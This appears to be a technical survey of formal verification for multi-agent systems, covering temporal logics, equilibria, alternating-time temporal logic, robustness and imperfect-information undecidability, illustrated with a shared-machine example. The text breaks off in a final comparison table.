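# Verifying safety when other agents are adversarial or deviate strategically

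## Safety properties, strategies and what is assumed about other agents

Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive search to determine whether a model of a computer system meets a precisely stated requirement in all its behaviours. Early proof methods, such as Robert Floyd's, dealt with programs that run as a single process. Proof is needed even more for concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side, because the processes can interleave in far too many ways for ordinary testing to cover well. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) warned that a concurrent program that had not been proved correct would probably contain subtle errors.

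The processes of a concurrent program normally work for one owner. *Rational Verification* (Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2021) reserves the term multi-agent system for software whose components act for different people or organisations, and does not assume that their preferences agree. Its example is eBay, where a fixed closing time leads bidders to wait until the last possible moment, which they call sniping. Sniping is one of countless bidding sequences that the software permits, and only the bidders' interests explain why it is so common. To show that a multi-agent system is safe, one therefore has to assume something about how the other agents will behave, and the value of the result depends on that assumption.

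### Runs and temporal logic

A state-transition model, or Kripke structure, has a finite set of states, an initial state, arrows from each state to its possible successors, and labels that record which basic facts hold in each state. A run is an infinite path along the arrows from the initial state. If a system stops, the model repeats its last state forever.

In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) as a language for requirements on runs. Its formulas combine the labels with "not" (¬), "and", "or" and four operators that refer to time:

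- X φ ("next"): φ is true at the next position of the run.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true now or at some later position, and φ is true at every position before that.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always"): φ is true now and at every later position.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first position. The operators can be nested. G F p means that at every position, p holds then or later, so p holds infinitely often. F G p means that p always holds from some position on.

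Model checking, which dates from 1981, tests whether every run of a model satisfies a formula. If Runs(K) is the set of runs of the model K, and Sat(φ) is the set of sequences that satisfy φ, the question is whether Runs(K) ⊆ Sat(φ). When the answer is no, most practical tools return a counterexample, a run on which the formula fails. For a requirement such as G ¬crash, the checker searches a graph, following every transition from the initial state to see whether it can reach a crash state. For LTL in general, Abate and colleagues give a running time that grows with |K| · 2^|φ|. The exponential factor is less of a problem than the size of the model, because requirements tend to be short. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) point out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* that the number of states is typically exponential in the size of the system's description.

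### Safety and liveness

Lamport distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In his example of safety, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The first never writes to a full buffer, and the second never reads from an empty one. He proved this with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of either process preserves. Such a proof covers runs of any length without listing them.

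*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines liveness, along with a matching definition of safety, by treating a property as a set P of infinite state sequences. P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into P, so a violation happens at an identifiable moment. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence can be continued into a sequence in P, so no finite observation can refute it. For example, mutual exclusion, under which two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time, is a safety property, and starvation freedom, under which a process makes progress infinitely often, is a liveness property.

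Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Waiting U served" has a safety part (the waiting does not stop before service) and a liveness part (service eventually comes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part contains every sequence whose finite prefixes can each be extended to a sequence in P. The liveness part contains P and every sequence outside the safety part.

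Safety properties have a practical advantage when some agents are saboteurs, because any successful sabotage happens after finitely many steps and a finite record shows it. But safety alone is easy to satisfy, since a system in which no agent ever acts meets most safety properties. A useful description of a multi-agent system therefore pairs a safety property for the whole system with a goal for each agent.

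### Several agents choosing at once

A Kripke structure records the possible transitions between states but not which agent chooses them. This is adequate for what Alur and colleagues call a closed system, whose own state determines its behaviour. An open system's behaviour also depends on choices made by its environment. For an open system, one can still ask whether all runs satisfy a formula or whether some run does, but one can also ask whether the system can make its own choices so that the formula holds whatever the environment chooses.

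They pose that question using a concurrent game structure, which Abate and colleagues write as a tuple (N, S, s₀, (Aᵢ), δ). Here N is a finite set of agents, S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the initial state and Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. The transition function δ takes a state and one action from each agent and returns the next state. Labels mark the states as before. All agents choose at the same time, so none of them knows the others' current choice. A Kripke structure is the special case with a single agent, and in a turn-based game only one agent has a real choice in each state.

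Suppose three agents share a machine. In each round, every agent either requests the machine or waits. If exactly one agent requests it, the machine serves that agent. If none do, it stays idle for the round. If two or more do, it breaks permanently.

The example is a concurrent game structure with N = {1, 2, 3} and Aᵢ = {request, wait} for each agent i. Its five states are idle (the initial state), serve₁, serve₂, serve₃ and broken. From every state except broken, δ leads to serveᵢ if only agent i requests, to idle if all three wait, and to broken if two or more request. From broken, every joint action leads back to broken. Each state has eight joint actions, so there are forty transitions in all. The label servedᵢ is true only in serveᵢ, and the label "broken" is true only in the state broken.

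The safety property is G ¬broken. The goal of agent i is γᵢ = G F servedᵢ, which means the machine serves agent i infinitely often. On its own, γᵢ is a liveness property, but under these rules a break makes all three goals impossible to achieve.

A strategy for agent i is a function σᵢ from finite histories of states to actions in Aᵢ. Each action can depend on the whole history so far, so agent 1 might request in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, or wait until the machine has served both of the others. Since a strategy covers infinitely many histories, software has to represent it in a finite form, usually a finite-state machine that reads states and outputs actions.

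A strategy profile σ contains one strategy for each agent. If the model has no randomness, σ determines a single run, ρ(σ). If agent 1 requests in rounds 1, 4, 7, …, agent 2 in rounds 2, 5, 8, … and agent 3 in rounds 3, 6, 9, …, the run is idle, serve₁, serve₂, serve₃, serve₁ and so on. A deviation is a change of strategy by one agent or a coalition while the others keep theirs. If agent 2 instead requests in every round, the run goes from idle to broken and stays there.

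### Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium

Whether an agent has a reason to deviate depends on its preferences. Abate and colleagues let each agent prefer every run that satisfies its goal to every run that does not, with indifference otherwise. Write (σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′) for the profile that results when agent i switches to σᵢ′ and the rest keep to σ. The profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every strategy σᵢ′ of that agent:

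if ρ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′) satisfies γᵢ, then ρ(σ) already satisfies γᵢ.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent whose goal fails could have achieved it by changing only its own strategy. A game may have many equilibria or none. For safety, it matters that the definition considers deviations by one agent at a time, so a strategy profile can be an equilibrium even if two agents would gain by changing their strategies together. It also matters that only deviations that benefit the agent making them count. An agent whose goal is out of reach gains nothing by any change, so an equilibrium can assign it any behaviour, including destructive behaviour.

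In games that unfold over time, a Nash equilibrium can also depend on a threat that a player would have no reason to carry out. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) gives the example of two people who may sign a document one after the other. Both earn money if both sign, and otherwise neither earns anything. "Neither ever signs" is a Nash equilibrium, because a person who changes strategy alone still earns nothing. But it depends on the second person refusing to sign even after the first has signed, when signing would earn them both money. Brice calls this a non-credible threat. He describes a traffic protocol with the same flaw, in which all the other cars stop forever if one jumps the queue. The threat might deter queue-jumping if drivers believed it, but they have little reason to, since the others would still want to reach their destinations.

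Subgame-perfect equilibrium removes such threats. For a finite history h, let σ|h be what the profile σ prescribes after h. Then σ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, for every h, including histories that σ would never produce, σ|h is a Nash equilibrium of the game that continues from h. In the signing game, only the profile in which both sign is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Brice notes that some classes of games always have a Nash equilibrium but may lack a subgame-perfect one.

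### Four assumptions about co-players

Relative to the agent or group whose guarantee is at stake, every other agent is a co-player. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, supply a neat way to write down what one assumes about them. An assumption is a non-empty set Ω of strategies that the environment might use. Their environment is a single opponent, but the definition carries over if Ω contains joint strategies τ of all the co-players. A strategy σ of the group then guarantees a property φ under the assumption Ω if

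∀τ ∈ Ω: ρ(σ, τ) satisfies φ.

Four choices of Ω cover most of the literature. Let τ⁰ be the plan that the co-players are supposed to follow.

| What one assumes about the co-players | Strategies in Ω | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| They follow a fixed plan | τ⁰ alone | Ordinary model checking |
| They are rational | Every τ that belongs to an equilibrium | Rational verification |
| At most k of them collude or sabotage | Every τ that departs from τ⁰ for at most k co-players | Tests of resilience (colluders who want to gain) and immunity (arbitrary behaviour) |
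| They may do anything | Every τ | Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) |

*Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) introduced the rational case to system design, arguing that the agents around a system usually have objectives other than making it fail. "Rational" still needs a definition, and different solution concepts, such as Nash equilibrium and subgame-perfect equilibrium, give different sets Ω. *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) acknowledges that rational verification establishes correctness when the other agents act in line with their objectives, but not in all conceivable scenarios.

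A smaller Ω is a stronger assumption because it excludes more possibilities. It also gives a weaker guarantee, because a statement about every τ in a large set also covers each smaller set inside it. Of the four assumptions, the fixed plan is the strongest and "anything at all" is the weakest. Raising k from zero to the number of co-players moves step by step from the strongest to the weakest.

The assumption that co-players are rational does not fit into that ordering. In an equilibrium, all the co-players may deviate from the plan at once, and the plan itself may not be an equilibrium. Conversely, no equilibrium includes a saboteur who gives up a goal it could have reached. Safety against rational co-players therefore does not imply safety against one saboteur, or vice versa.

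If the group's strategy σ is safe against every strategy τ of the other agents, it is also safe against rational agents, as long as the group plays σ. Abate and colleagues consider equilibria of the entire system, in which the group may also play something other than σ, so the existence of a safe σ does not by itself determine whether those equilibria are safe.

Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis*, call a fully antagonistic environment a bold abstraction, but a simple and sound one, because a strategy that wins against an adversary wins against anybody. However, assuming an adversary can miss solutions. In one of their examples, a player has to pass through a state where the opponent can hold the game forever, so no strategy guarantees success against an adversary. But the opponent's own goal lies beyond that state, and an analysis that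 takes this goal into account finds a strategy that works.

For some co-players, the only sensible assumption is the worst case. Brice models a hydroelectric dam as a game against the weather and the demand for power. Rain has no goals to reason about, so he lets an adversary choose it. The strategy that avoids a flood is then to release water whenever the level is high.

When assuming that an opponent pursues a goal, it is a mistake to require only that "if the opponent reaches its goal, the player reaches its own". In an example from Brenguier and colleagues, the player can satisfy this requirement by steering to a state from which neither goal is reachable, because the if-clause is then false. Aminof and colleagues prevent this by accepting a formula as an assumption only if the environment can enforce it whatever the agent does.

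The requirement that Ω be non-empty has a similar purpose, since every σ guarantees every property against an empty set of strategies. This problem can arise when co-players are assumed to be rational. If a game has no equilibria, the claim that "the property holds in every equilibrium" is vacuously true and gives no assurance of safety.

Even the weakest assumption restricts what other agents can do, because the strategies in Ω use only actions that the modeller wrote down. In the shared-machine example, those actions are "request" and "wait". A guarantee against every strategy would cover any mixture of malice and error in the use of these two actions, but it would not cover an agent that unplugs the machine.

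## Guarantees that hold whatever the others do

Designers who know which actions the other agents can take, but nothing about their motives, can still ask what a group of agents can guarantee on its own. Alur and colleagues created alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to express such questions. Its central formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, means that coalition A has a joint strategy that makes ψ true whatever the other agents do.

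### The coalition operator

The operator describes a game between a protagonist, who picks actions for every member of the coalition A, and an antagonist, who picks them for all the other agents. The protagonist picks first in each round and wins if the resulting run satisfies ψ.

For the exact definition, let F_A contain one strategy for each member of A. Let out(q, F_A) be the set of runs from state q in which the members of A follow F_A and the other agents take any actions they like. Then:

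q satisfies ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ if there is an F_A such that every run in out(q, F_A) satisfies ψ.

The coalition A must commit to its strategies first, and those strategies must ensure ψ on every run that the other agents can bring about. If A is empty, the formula means that all runs satisfy ψ, which is what ordinary model checking verifies. If A contains every agent, the formula means that at least one run satisfies ψ.

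Alur and colleagues illustrate the added precision with a protocol for the Gigamax, a computer with several processors that share memory. Its designers wanted to rule out deadlock, in which a processor can never again access a memory cell. An earlier verification had checked that from every reachable state, some run leads to processor a reading the cell and some run leads to it writing. But such a run may need the help of all the other processors. Replacing "some run" with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write requires that processor a can get access even if the others do not help.

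In ATL, every temporal operator must come directly after a coalition operator, while the larger logic ATL* allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. The difference matters for goals such as "served infinitely often". For example, an agent might be able to stay in its starting state or leave for a state where p holds, after which p never holds again. The ATL formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is true at the start because the agent can stay there forever and keep the option of reaching p, but the ATL* formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G F p is false because the agent can reach p only once. The inner coalition operator in the first formula lets the agent choose a new strategy. Inner coalition operators in ATL* do the same, so ATL* cannot hold one agent's strategy fixed while another deviates, as the definition of an equilibrium requires.

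### Computing what a coalition can keep safe

To check whether coalition A can keep a system safe forever, a model checker works backwards from the danger:

1. Start with the set Z of all safe states.
2. Remove every state in which A has no joint action that keeps the next state in Z against every reply.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G safe is true in exactly the states that remain. In each of them, the coalition has a joint action that leads only to remaining states, so it can keep the system among them forever. In a removed state, the other agents can answer every joint action with a reply that leads out of the set, and a series of such replies ends in a violation after finitely many rounds. The procedure always stops because a finite model has finitely many states to remove.

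It also gives a strategy, which is to play a joint action in each remaining state that keeps the system in the set. This strategy depends only on the current state. In a survey of temporal logics for games, Laroussinie (2010) notes that such memoryless strategies are enough for ATL but not for ATL*. For example, an agent that has to visit two places may need to turn left the first time it reaches a junction and right the second time.

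In the shared-machine example, the safe states are idle, serve₁, serve₂ and serve₃. Each joint action has the same effect in all four states, so one analysis covers them.

Agent 1 cannot guarantee safety alone. If it requests the machine, agent 2 can request it too, and if it waits, agents 2 and 3 can both request it. The other agents can therefore break the machine whichever action agent 1 takes, so the first pass removes all four states and ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬broken is false. By symmetry, agents 2 and 3 cannot guarantee safety alone either.

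Agents 1 and 2 together can guarantee safety by both waiting. The next state is then idle or serve₃, depending on agent 3, so the first pass removes nothing, the procedure stops, and ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ¬broken is true. Waiting is their only safe joint action, because agent 3 can collide with any single request and two requests collide with each other.

Agents 1 and 2 therefore keep the machine intact by never using it. They cannot guarantee that agent 1 gets even one turn. To check ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F served₁, the model checker starts from the target state serve₁ and adds states from which the coalition can force a move into the set. It finds none, because agent 3 can respond to agent 1's request by making its own.

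| Coalition | Can it guarantee that the machine never breaks? | Can it guarantee that the machine serves each member infinitely often? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | No | No |
| Any two agents | Yes, if both always wait | No |
| All three agents | Yes, for instance by taking turns | Yes, by taking turns |

The guarantee for two agents holds whatever the third does, but only if both keep to their agreement. ATL assumes this cooperation and does not check whether agents 1 and 2 would keep waiting while the machine serves agent 3.

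One pass is enough in these cases because a single collision is fatal. If a first collision only damaged the machine and a second broke it, the check for agent 1 would take two passes to empty the set. The first would remove the damaged states, and the second would remove the undamaged ones, because agent 1 cannot guarantee that it will prevent damage.

### When neither side can force the outcome

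Agent 1 cannot keep the machine safe, and agents 2 and 3 can break it for certain by both requesting. But when agents choose at the same time, one side may be unable to enforce an outcome even if the other side cannot prevent it.

In the game of matching pennies, two players simultaneously show heads or tails. Let p mean that the coins match. Player 1 has no strategy that enforces p, because player 2 might show the opposite side, and player 2 has no strategy that prevents p, because player 1 might show the same side. Both ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X p and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X ¬p are therefore false. Players who toss their coins can each win half the time, but ATL strategies involve no chance. In turn-based games, for every coalition and ATL* objective, either the coalition can enforce the objective or the remaining agents can prevent it.

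A failed check of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G safe proves that the other agents have some harmful response to each defence A could use. It does not prove that they have one plan that does harm against every defence, so they may have to know the defence to find the response. If the defence is a deterministic program, an attacker who obtains a copy can study it and work out the response in advance.

### What the checks cost

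Alur and colleagues proved that ATL model checking takes time O(m · ℓ), where m is the number of transitions in the model and ℓ is the length of the formula. They split each simultaneous choice into two moves. The coalition picks a joint action, which leads to an intermediate state, and the opponents then reply. The resulting turn-based game has a size proportional to m, and known algorithms solve it in linear time.

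However, m grows quickly with the number of agents. With n agents, the shared-machine example has n + 2 states and 2ⁿ joint actions in each, so the 40 transitions for three agents become about 23 million for twenty. A short rule such as "if two or more agents request, the machine breaks" can replace a long list of transitions, but Laroussinie reports that when the input consists of such rules, ATL model checking is at least as hard as every problem in NP. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, study compact descriptions of whole systems, which tools such as the model checker MCMAS also use. They show that when agents see only part of the state, the problem is complete for the class P^NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist. The polynomial bound for ATL therefore applies only when the model is already written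 out in full.

Model checking ATL* takes far more computation. The problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in 2^(2^p(n)) steps for some polynomial p of the input size n. The extra computation comes from the formula. The coalition has to act before it knows how the run will continue, so the checker needs an automaton that reads the run state by state and tracks which of the formula's requirements are still unmet. The number of states this automaton needs may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. If the formula has a fixed size, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model.

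This difficulty already arises with two players. Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, considered a system that receives inputs from its environment and produces outputs. Given an LTL formula about these inputs and outputs, the synthesis problem is to build a program whose outputs make the formula true for every sequence of inputs. In ATL* terms, the system needs a winning strategy in a model that allows every input and every output at each step.

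A formula can be true on some runs even if no program can guarantee it whatever the environment does. For example, G (grant ↔ X request) requires the system to issue a grant exactly when a request will arrive at the next step, but the environment can wait for the system's choice and then do the opposite. Alur and colleagues used synthesis to prove that ATL* is as hard as stated above, and their proof works even with a model of fixed size.

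Restricting the formulas can bring the cost down. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, allow specifications of the form

(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ),

which say that if the environment does certain things infinitely often, the system does certain other things infinitely often. For these, the effort is quadratic in the number of states, counted in operations on whole sets of states.

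### A model checker for ATL*

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes ATL* as the dominant specification language for multi-agent verification tools, but full ATL* had no dedicated model checker until Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025) built one in *ATL\*AS*. The tool stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that often let a computer handle very many states without listing them.

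For systems that stop after finitely many steps, the tool translates the formula into a finite automaton, combines it with the model, and then runs the removal procedure described above. A combined state counts as unsafe if the system has stopped there without satisfying the formula. For systems that run forever, the tool builds a parity game, in which every position has a number and the coalition wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even.

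The tests ran on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. On a finite-run benchmark built around a counter, a version that lists states one by one took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states. The version with decision diagrams took less than an hour and a half for more than three million. Formula length was a bigger obstacle than the number of states. On a model with only about 1,000 states, running time rose exponentially once the formula required a sequence of twelve or more events. At nineteen events, every translation program tested ran out of resources.

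Infinite runs are harder still to check, often by several orders of magnitude. Even so, the new tool compares well with MCMAS-SL[1G], an older checker for a more expressive logic. On a model of six processes competing for a resource, with just 257 states, the new tool took 21 seconds and MCMAS-SL[1G] took almost 17 hours.

They also modelled an attack on a company network with five servers, one attacker and two automated defenders who share a budget. The attacker can scan a server, break in and gain administrator privileges. The defenders can monitor a server, remove an intruder or restore the server from a clean copy, and each action uses some of their budget. A rule converts the alerts the defenders observe into a suspicion level that determines which actions they may take. The tool checked versions with over a million states in less than an hour.

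For ten-step attacks on confidential data, the smallest budget that gave the defenders a winning strategy depended on the rule for setting suspicion. It was 10 units when suspicion was proportional to the danger of the alerts, 12 when it jumped to the highest level at any critical alert, and 14 under two other rules.

These budgets guarantee only that the server is uncompromised at the end of a run, because the formula is ⟨⟨D₁, D₂⟩⟩F G ¬compromised₁ and, on a finite run, F G means that the condition holds in the final state. The formula would still be true if an attacker controlled the server for several steps, copied the data and lost access before the end. Keeping data confidential requires the safety property G ¬compromised₁, which may need a larger budget. The defenders' strategies can also depend on facts that real defenders would not see, so in practice 10 units may be too few even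 to satisfy the original formula.

### When assumptions fail slightly

A worst-case check can include mild assumptions about the co-players. In a railway example from Alur and colleagues, a train asks to enter a crossing, and a controller can grant, deny or delay the request. The train cannot guarantee entry, because the controller may deny every request. But if the controller must grant requests infinitely often whenever the train has a request open infinitely often, the train can get in by asking again after each denial. A weaker condition, which binds the controller only if a request stays open without interruption from some point on, does not help, because a controller that promptly denies each request satisfies it.

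Assumptions about how other agents behave are normally all-or-nothing. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) discusses an electricity grid whose utility companies promise to keep supply stable as long as all consumers stay within agreed limits. If this promise is written as an ATL* formula, the formula stays true even if one consumer exceeds the limit once and the companies then let the grid fail permanently.

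Robust ATL replaces true and false with five values that grade how well a run satisfies "always p":

| Value | What happens to p on the run |
|---|---|
| 1111 | It holds at every position |
| 0111 | It fails, but only finitely often |
| 0011 | It holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | It holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | It never holds |

The value of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ applied to "always p" is the highest value that coalition A can enforce. An implication has the full value 1111 if the value of its conclusion is at least as high as that of its assumption, and otherwise it has the value of the conclusion. In the grid example, a strategy that achieves 1111 must therefore ensure that supply fails at most finitely often if consumers break the limit finitely often.

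Murano and colleagues compute these values by solving one game for each grade, and the complexity classes are the same as for ATL and ATL*. They left an implementation to future work.

The scale suits faults that a system recovers from. It does not measure how long a failure lasts, so a one-second failure and a century-long one both count as 0111. Some failures also skip the middle grades. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 take turns on the shared machine, assuming that agent 3 always waits, and that a single request from agent 3 breaks the machine permanently. If agent 3 makes one request, "agent 3 waits" has the value 0111, but "not broken" has only 0001. Because the damage is irreversible, the useful result here is that the arrangement is not robust at all.

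### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Brice illustrates the classic complaint with a self-driving car that must not kill anyone and should, if possible, reach its destination. If every other driver might be conspiring to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to leave the car locked in a garage. Agents 1 and 2 do much the same when they protect the machine by never using it.

The roboticists Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020) raise a similar objection in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, writing that planning against adversaries is generally intractable and makes robots overcautious. They treat other drivers as distracted and potentially dangerous only for an initial period, and look for an equilibrium under that assumption. The car can then drive in traffic, but its protection depends on other drivers paying attention again by the end of that period.

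Brice does not reject the worst-case standard, though. He describes a hospital elevator that must eventually reach every requested floor, even if a mischievous child keeps pressing the button for floor 1, because patients depend on it. This elevator can keep moving and still be safe, because it can visit the floors in a fixed order and the child can add requests but cannot block its movement. On the shared machine, by contrast, any agent can ruin another agent's turn. How much a worst-case guarantee restricts a system depends largely on how much power the system gives each co-player, and designers can often change that.

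The worst case can also arise without malice. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) examines a neural network that learned to drive in a highway simulator. When the car in front made an emergency stop and the network's car had only its minimum braking power, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 test runs. Cars in front had very rarely braked in the simulator, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond.

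A worst-case analysis of that situation would still allow the car to drive. The modeller can assume that the vehicle in front may brake at any moment, as hard as its brakes allow, but will not turn round and drive into oncoming traffic. The car can then avoid hitting it by keeping a sufficient distance. This model restricts what other drivers can do without assuming anything about their goals.

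## Guarantees when agents cannot see everything

In ordinary ATL, every agent can react to any detail of the state, as the defenders in the company-network model can. The claim that a coalition can keep a system safe may therefore depend on its members reacting to facts they cannot observe.

Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, illustrate the problem with a bank robbery. A banker sets the code of a vault to 0 or 1. A robber then types a digit. The correct digit opens the vault, and the wrong one shuts the door and traps him. In ATL, the formula ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is true, because "type 0 if the code is 0, and type 1 if the code is 1" is a valid strategy. But the robber cannot carry it out, since the vault looks the same to him whichever code the banker chose.

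### What an agent sees and remembers

To exclude such strategies, the model needs one more component for each agent i, an indistinguishability relation ~ᵢ. Two states are related, written s ~ᵢ s′, if agent i makes the same observation in both. The agent must also have the same actions available in both, or the list of actions would give the difference away. A strategy σᵢ is uniform if it prescribes the same action wherever the agent observes the same thing:

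if s ~ᵢ s′, then σᵢ(s) = σᵢ(s′).

The robber has two uniform strategies at the keypad, "type 0" and "type 1". Each fails if the banker has set the other code, so ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is false at the start when strategies must be uniform.

The condition above applies to memoryless strategies, which depend only on the current state. A perfect-recall strategy can depend on the whole history, so to be uniform it must prescribe the same action after any two indistinguishable histories. Two histories are indistinguishable if they have the same length and look the same to the agent at every position.

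Memoryless strategies are enough for ATL when agents see everything, but not when their view is limited. Suppose each of the three agents sharing a machine sees only whether the machine has just served it and whether the machine is broken. With memoryless strategies, they can no longer take turns. In the idle state, each agent sees that it has not just been served. If two agents respond with a request, the machine breaks, and if none does, it stays idle forever. So exactly one agent, say agent 1, must request when it has not just been served. Agents 2 and 3 must wait when they have not just been served, so they never are.

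With perfect recall, the agents can count rounds, so taking turns works again. Agents 1 and 2 can still protect the machine by always waiting, which requires no observation or memory.

A modeller can give memoryless agents a limited memory by adding variables to the state, as Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*. For the shared machine, a visible counter that runs from 1 to 3 would be enough.

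### Having a winning strategy without knowing which

Now suppose that the banker has set the code to 0 and left, and the robber is at the keypad. The uniform strategy "type 0" will open the safe. The robber knows that some uniform strategy will work, because one works in each state he considers possible, but he does not know which one. Philosophers would say that he has de dicto knowledge (he knows that a winning strategy exists) but not de re knowledge (he does not know, of any particular strategy, that it wins).

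ATL with imperfect information has a version for each side of this distinction:

- Under the objective semantics, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in state q if the coalition A has uniform strategies that ensure ψ from q.
- Under the subjective semantics, the same strategies must also ensure ψ from every state that some member of A cannot distinguish from q.

With the code set to 0, the robber can open the safe in the objective sense but not in the subjective one.

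The appropriate version depends on who picks the strategy. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company that hires consultants to work out a plan. The consultants must know that the plan works, but the employees only have to be able to carry it out. A gang of robbers who can talk beforehand may combine their knowledge. If they have to coordinate on the spot, each must identify the same strategy and know that the others will identify it too.

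Under either version, the robber's lack of a sure strategy does not make the vault safe, because he may well get in by guessing. The banker's guarantee, ⟨⟨banker⟩⟩G ¬open, is false in this model because the vault would have to stay closed on every run, including those where the robber guesses correctly.

### Searching for a whole strategy at once

The backward search that makes ATL efficient to check gives the wrong answer here. Starting from the state where the safe is open, it adds the state with code 0, because typing 0 leads to the target, and the state with code 1, because typing 1 does. It then adds the initial state, which would mean that the robber can succeed. Each step is correct on its own, but the steps rely on different actions in states that the robber cannot tell apart. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) explains that this makes it difficult or impossible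 to build strategies step by step.

A checker for memoryless strategies can pick a complete uniform strategy, delete every transition that contradicts it, and run ordinary model checking on the rest. Testing one strategy is quick, but there may be exponentially many. For models that list every state, the problem is complete for Δ₂P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to a solver for NP problems. With full information, the same problem is in P.

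### Why perfect recall makes the problem undecidable

If agents cannot see everything but remember all they have seen, no algorithm can answer every question about what coalitions can enforce. Alur and colleagues announced this result based on unpublished work by Yannakakis, but the first full proof appeared in Dima and Ţiplea's *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

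The proof converts any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape, into a finite game for three agents. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true in this game exactly when the machine runs forever on an empty tape. Since no algorithm can decide that for all Turing machines, no algorithm can decide whether the ATL formula is true in all such games.

The game works as follows:

1. Agent 3 determines which part of the tape a run represents. Some runs stand for a cell and others for the boundary between two cells. All the runs that agent 3 could bring about, taken together at one moment, spell out the tape.
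2. Suppose that the Turing machine's head is on some cell and has to move right. In the run for that cell, agent 1 must name the correct transition, or the game enters an error state where "ok" is false.
3. Agent 1 cannot distinguish this run from the run for the boundary on the right, so it has to name the same transition there, and the state of the boundary run records it.
4. Agent 2 must now name the transition in the boundary run. It cannot distinguish that run from the run for the next cell, so it names the transition there too, and the head arrives.

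For left moves, agents 1 and 2 swap roles. The two agents can avoid the error state forever only by simulating the Turing machine correctly, and if the machine halts, they have no correct action to take.

This is a severe result for safety verification, because the model is finite and "always ok" is about as simple as a safety property can be. The proof also needs only primitive recursive strategies, which programs can compute using only loops whose limits are set before they start.

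Some individual cases can still be solved. If a coalition cannot guarantee a safety property, a checker that tries all the coalition's strategies for one round, then two, and so on will eventually reach a length at which they all fail. If the coalition can guarantee the property, a search through finite-state strategies may find one that works. But neither search is certain to end on every model.

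### Restrictions that restore decidability

In Dima and Ţiplea's game, agents 1 and 2 each see something the other does not. Hierarchical observation rules this out by requiring an order in which each agent sees at least as much as the next. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) proved in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that model checking is decidable under this condition, even for ATL\*. The condition suits a chain of command in which superiors see everything their subordinates see, but not two companies that each have private data.

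Another option is to assume that all actions are public. Agents may still start with private information, as in Battleship, where ship positions are hidden but both players see every shot. Model checking ATL* is then 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as with full information. The assumption is reasonable for an open auction, but in a system that may contain a saboteur, it excludes covert sabotage and private messages between conspirators.

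Restricting agents to memoryless strategies also restores decidability, at the price of agents that cannot learn from earlier observations unless the state stores them.

Equilibrium checking, which asks whether a property holds in some or all equilibria, has a similar limit. Abate and colleagues report results for reactive module games, in which each agent is a small program that controls some of the variables. When each agent sees only part of the state, equilibrium checking is undecidable for three or more players and takes doubly exponential time for two. The related problem of rational synthesis in turn-based games is also undecidable for three or more players, and is EXPTIME-complete for two. The decidable case therefore covers a system with one opponent, but not the three agents who share a machine.

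The model checker MCMAS-SLK, which can express Nash equilibria, avoids undecidability by allowing only memoryless strategies. This affects which equilibria it can find, since an agent cannot punish an earlier deviation unless the current state shows that it happened.

### Models written as programs

The Δ₂P result assumes that the input lists every state, but a program with 40 Boolean variables can have about a trillion states. The P^NEXP result of He and colleagues applies to compact descriptions that don't list every state. Their format consists of Boolean variables, a list of the variables each agent can observe, and Boolean formulas that define the initial states, the permitted actions and the transitions. The input languages of the model checkers MCMAS, NuSMV and MCK translate naturally into this format.

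The table compares the two kinds of input for memoryless strategies. "One-step ATL" covers only what a coalition can enforce in the next state.

| Logic | Every state listed | Boolean formulas |
|---|---|---|
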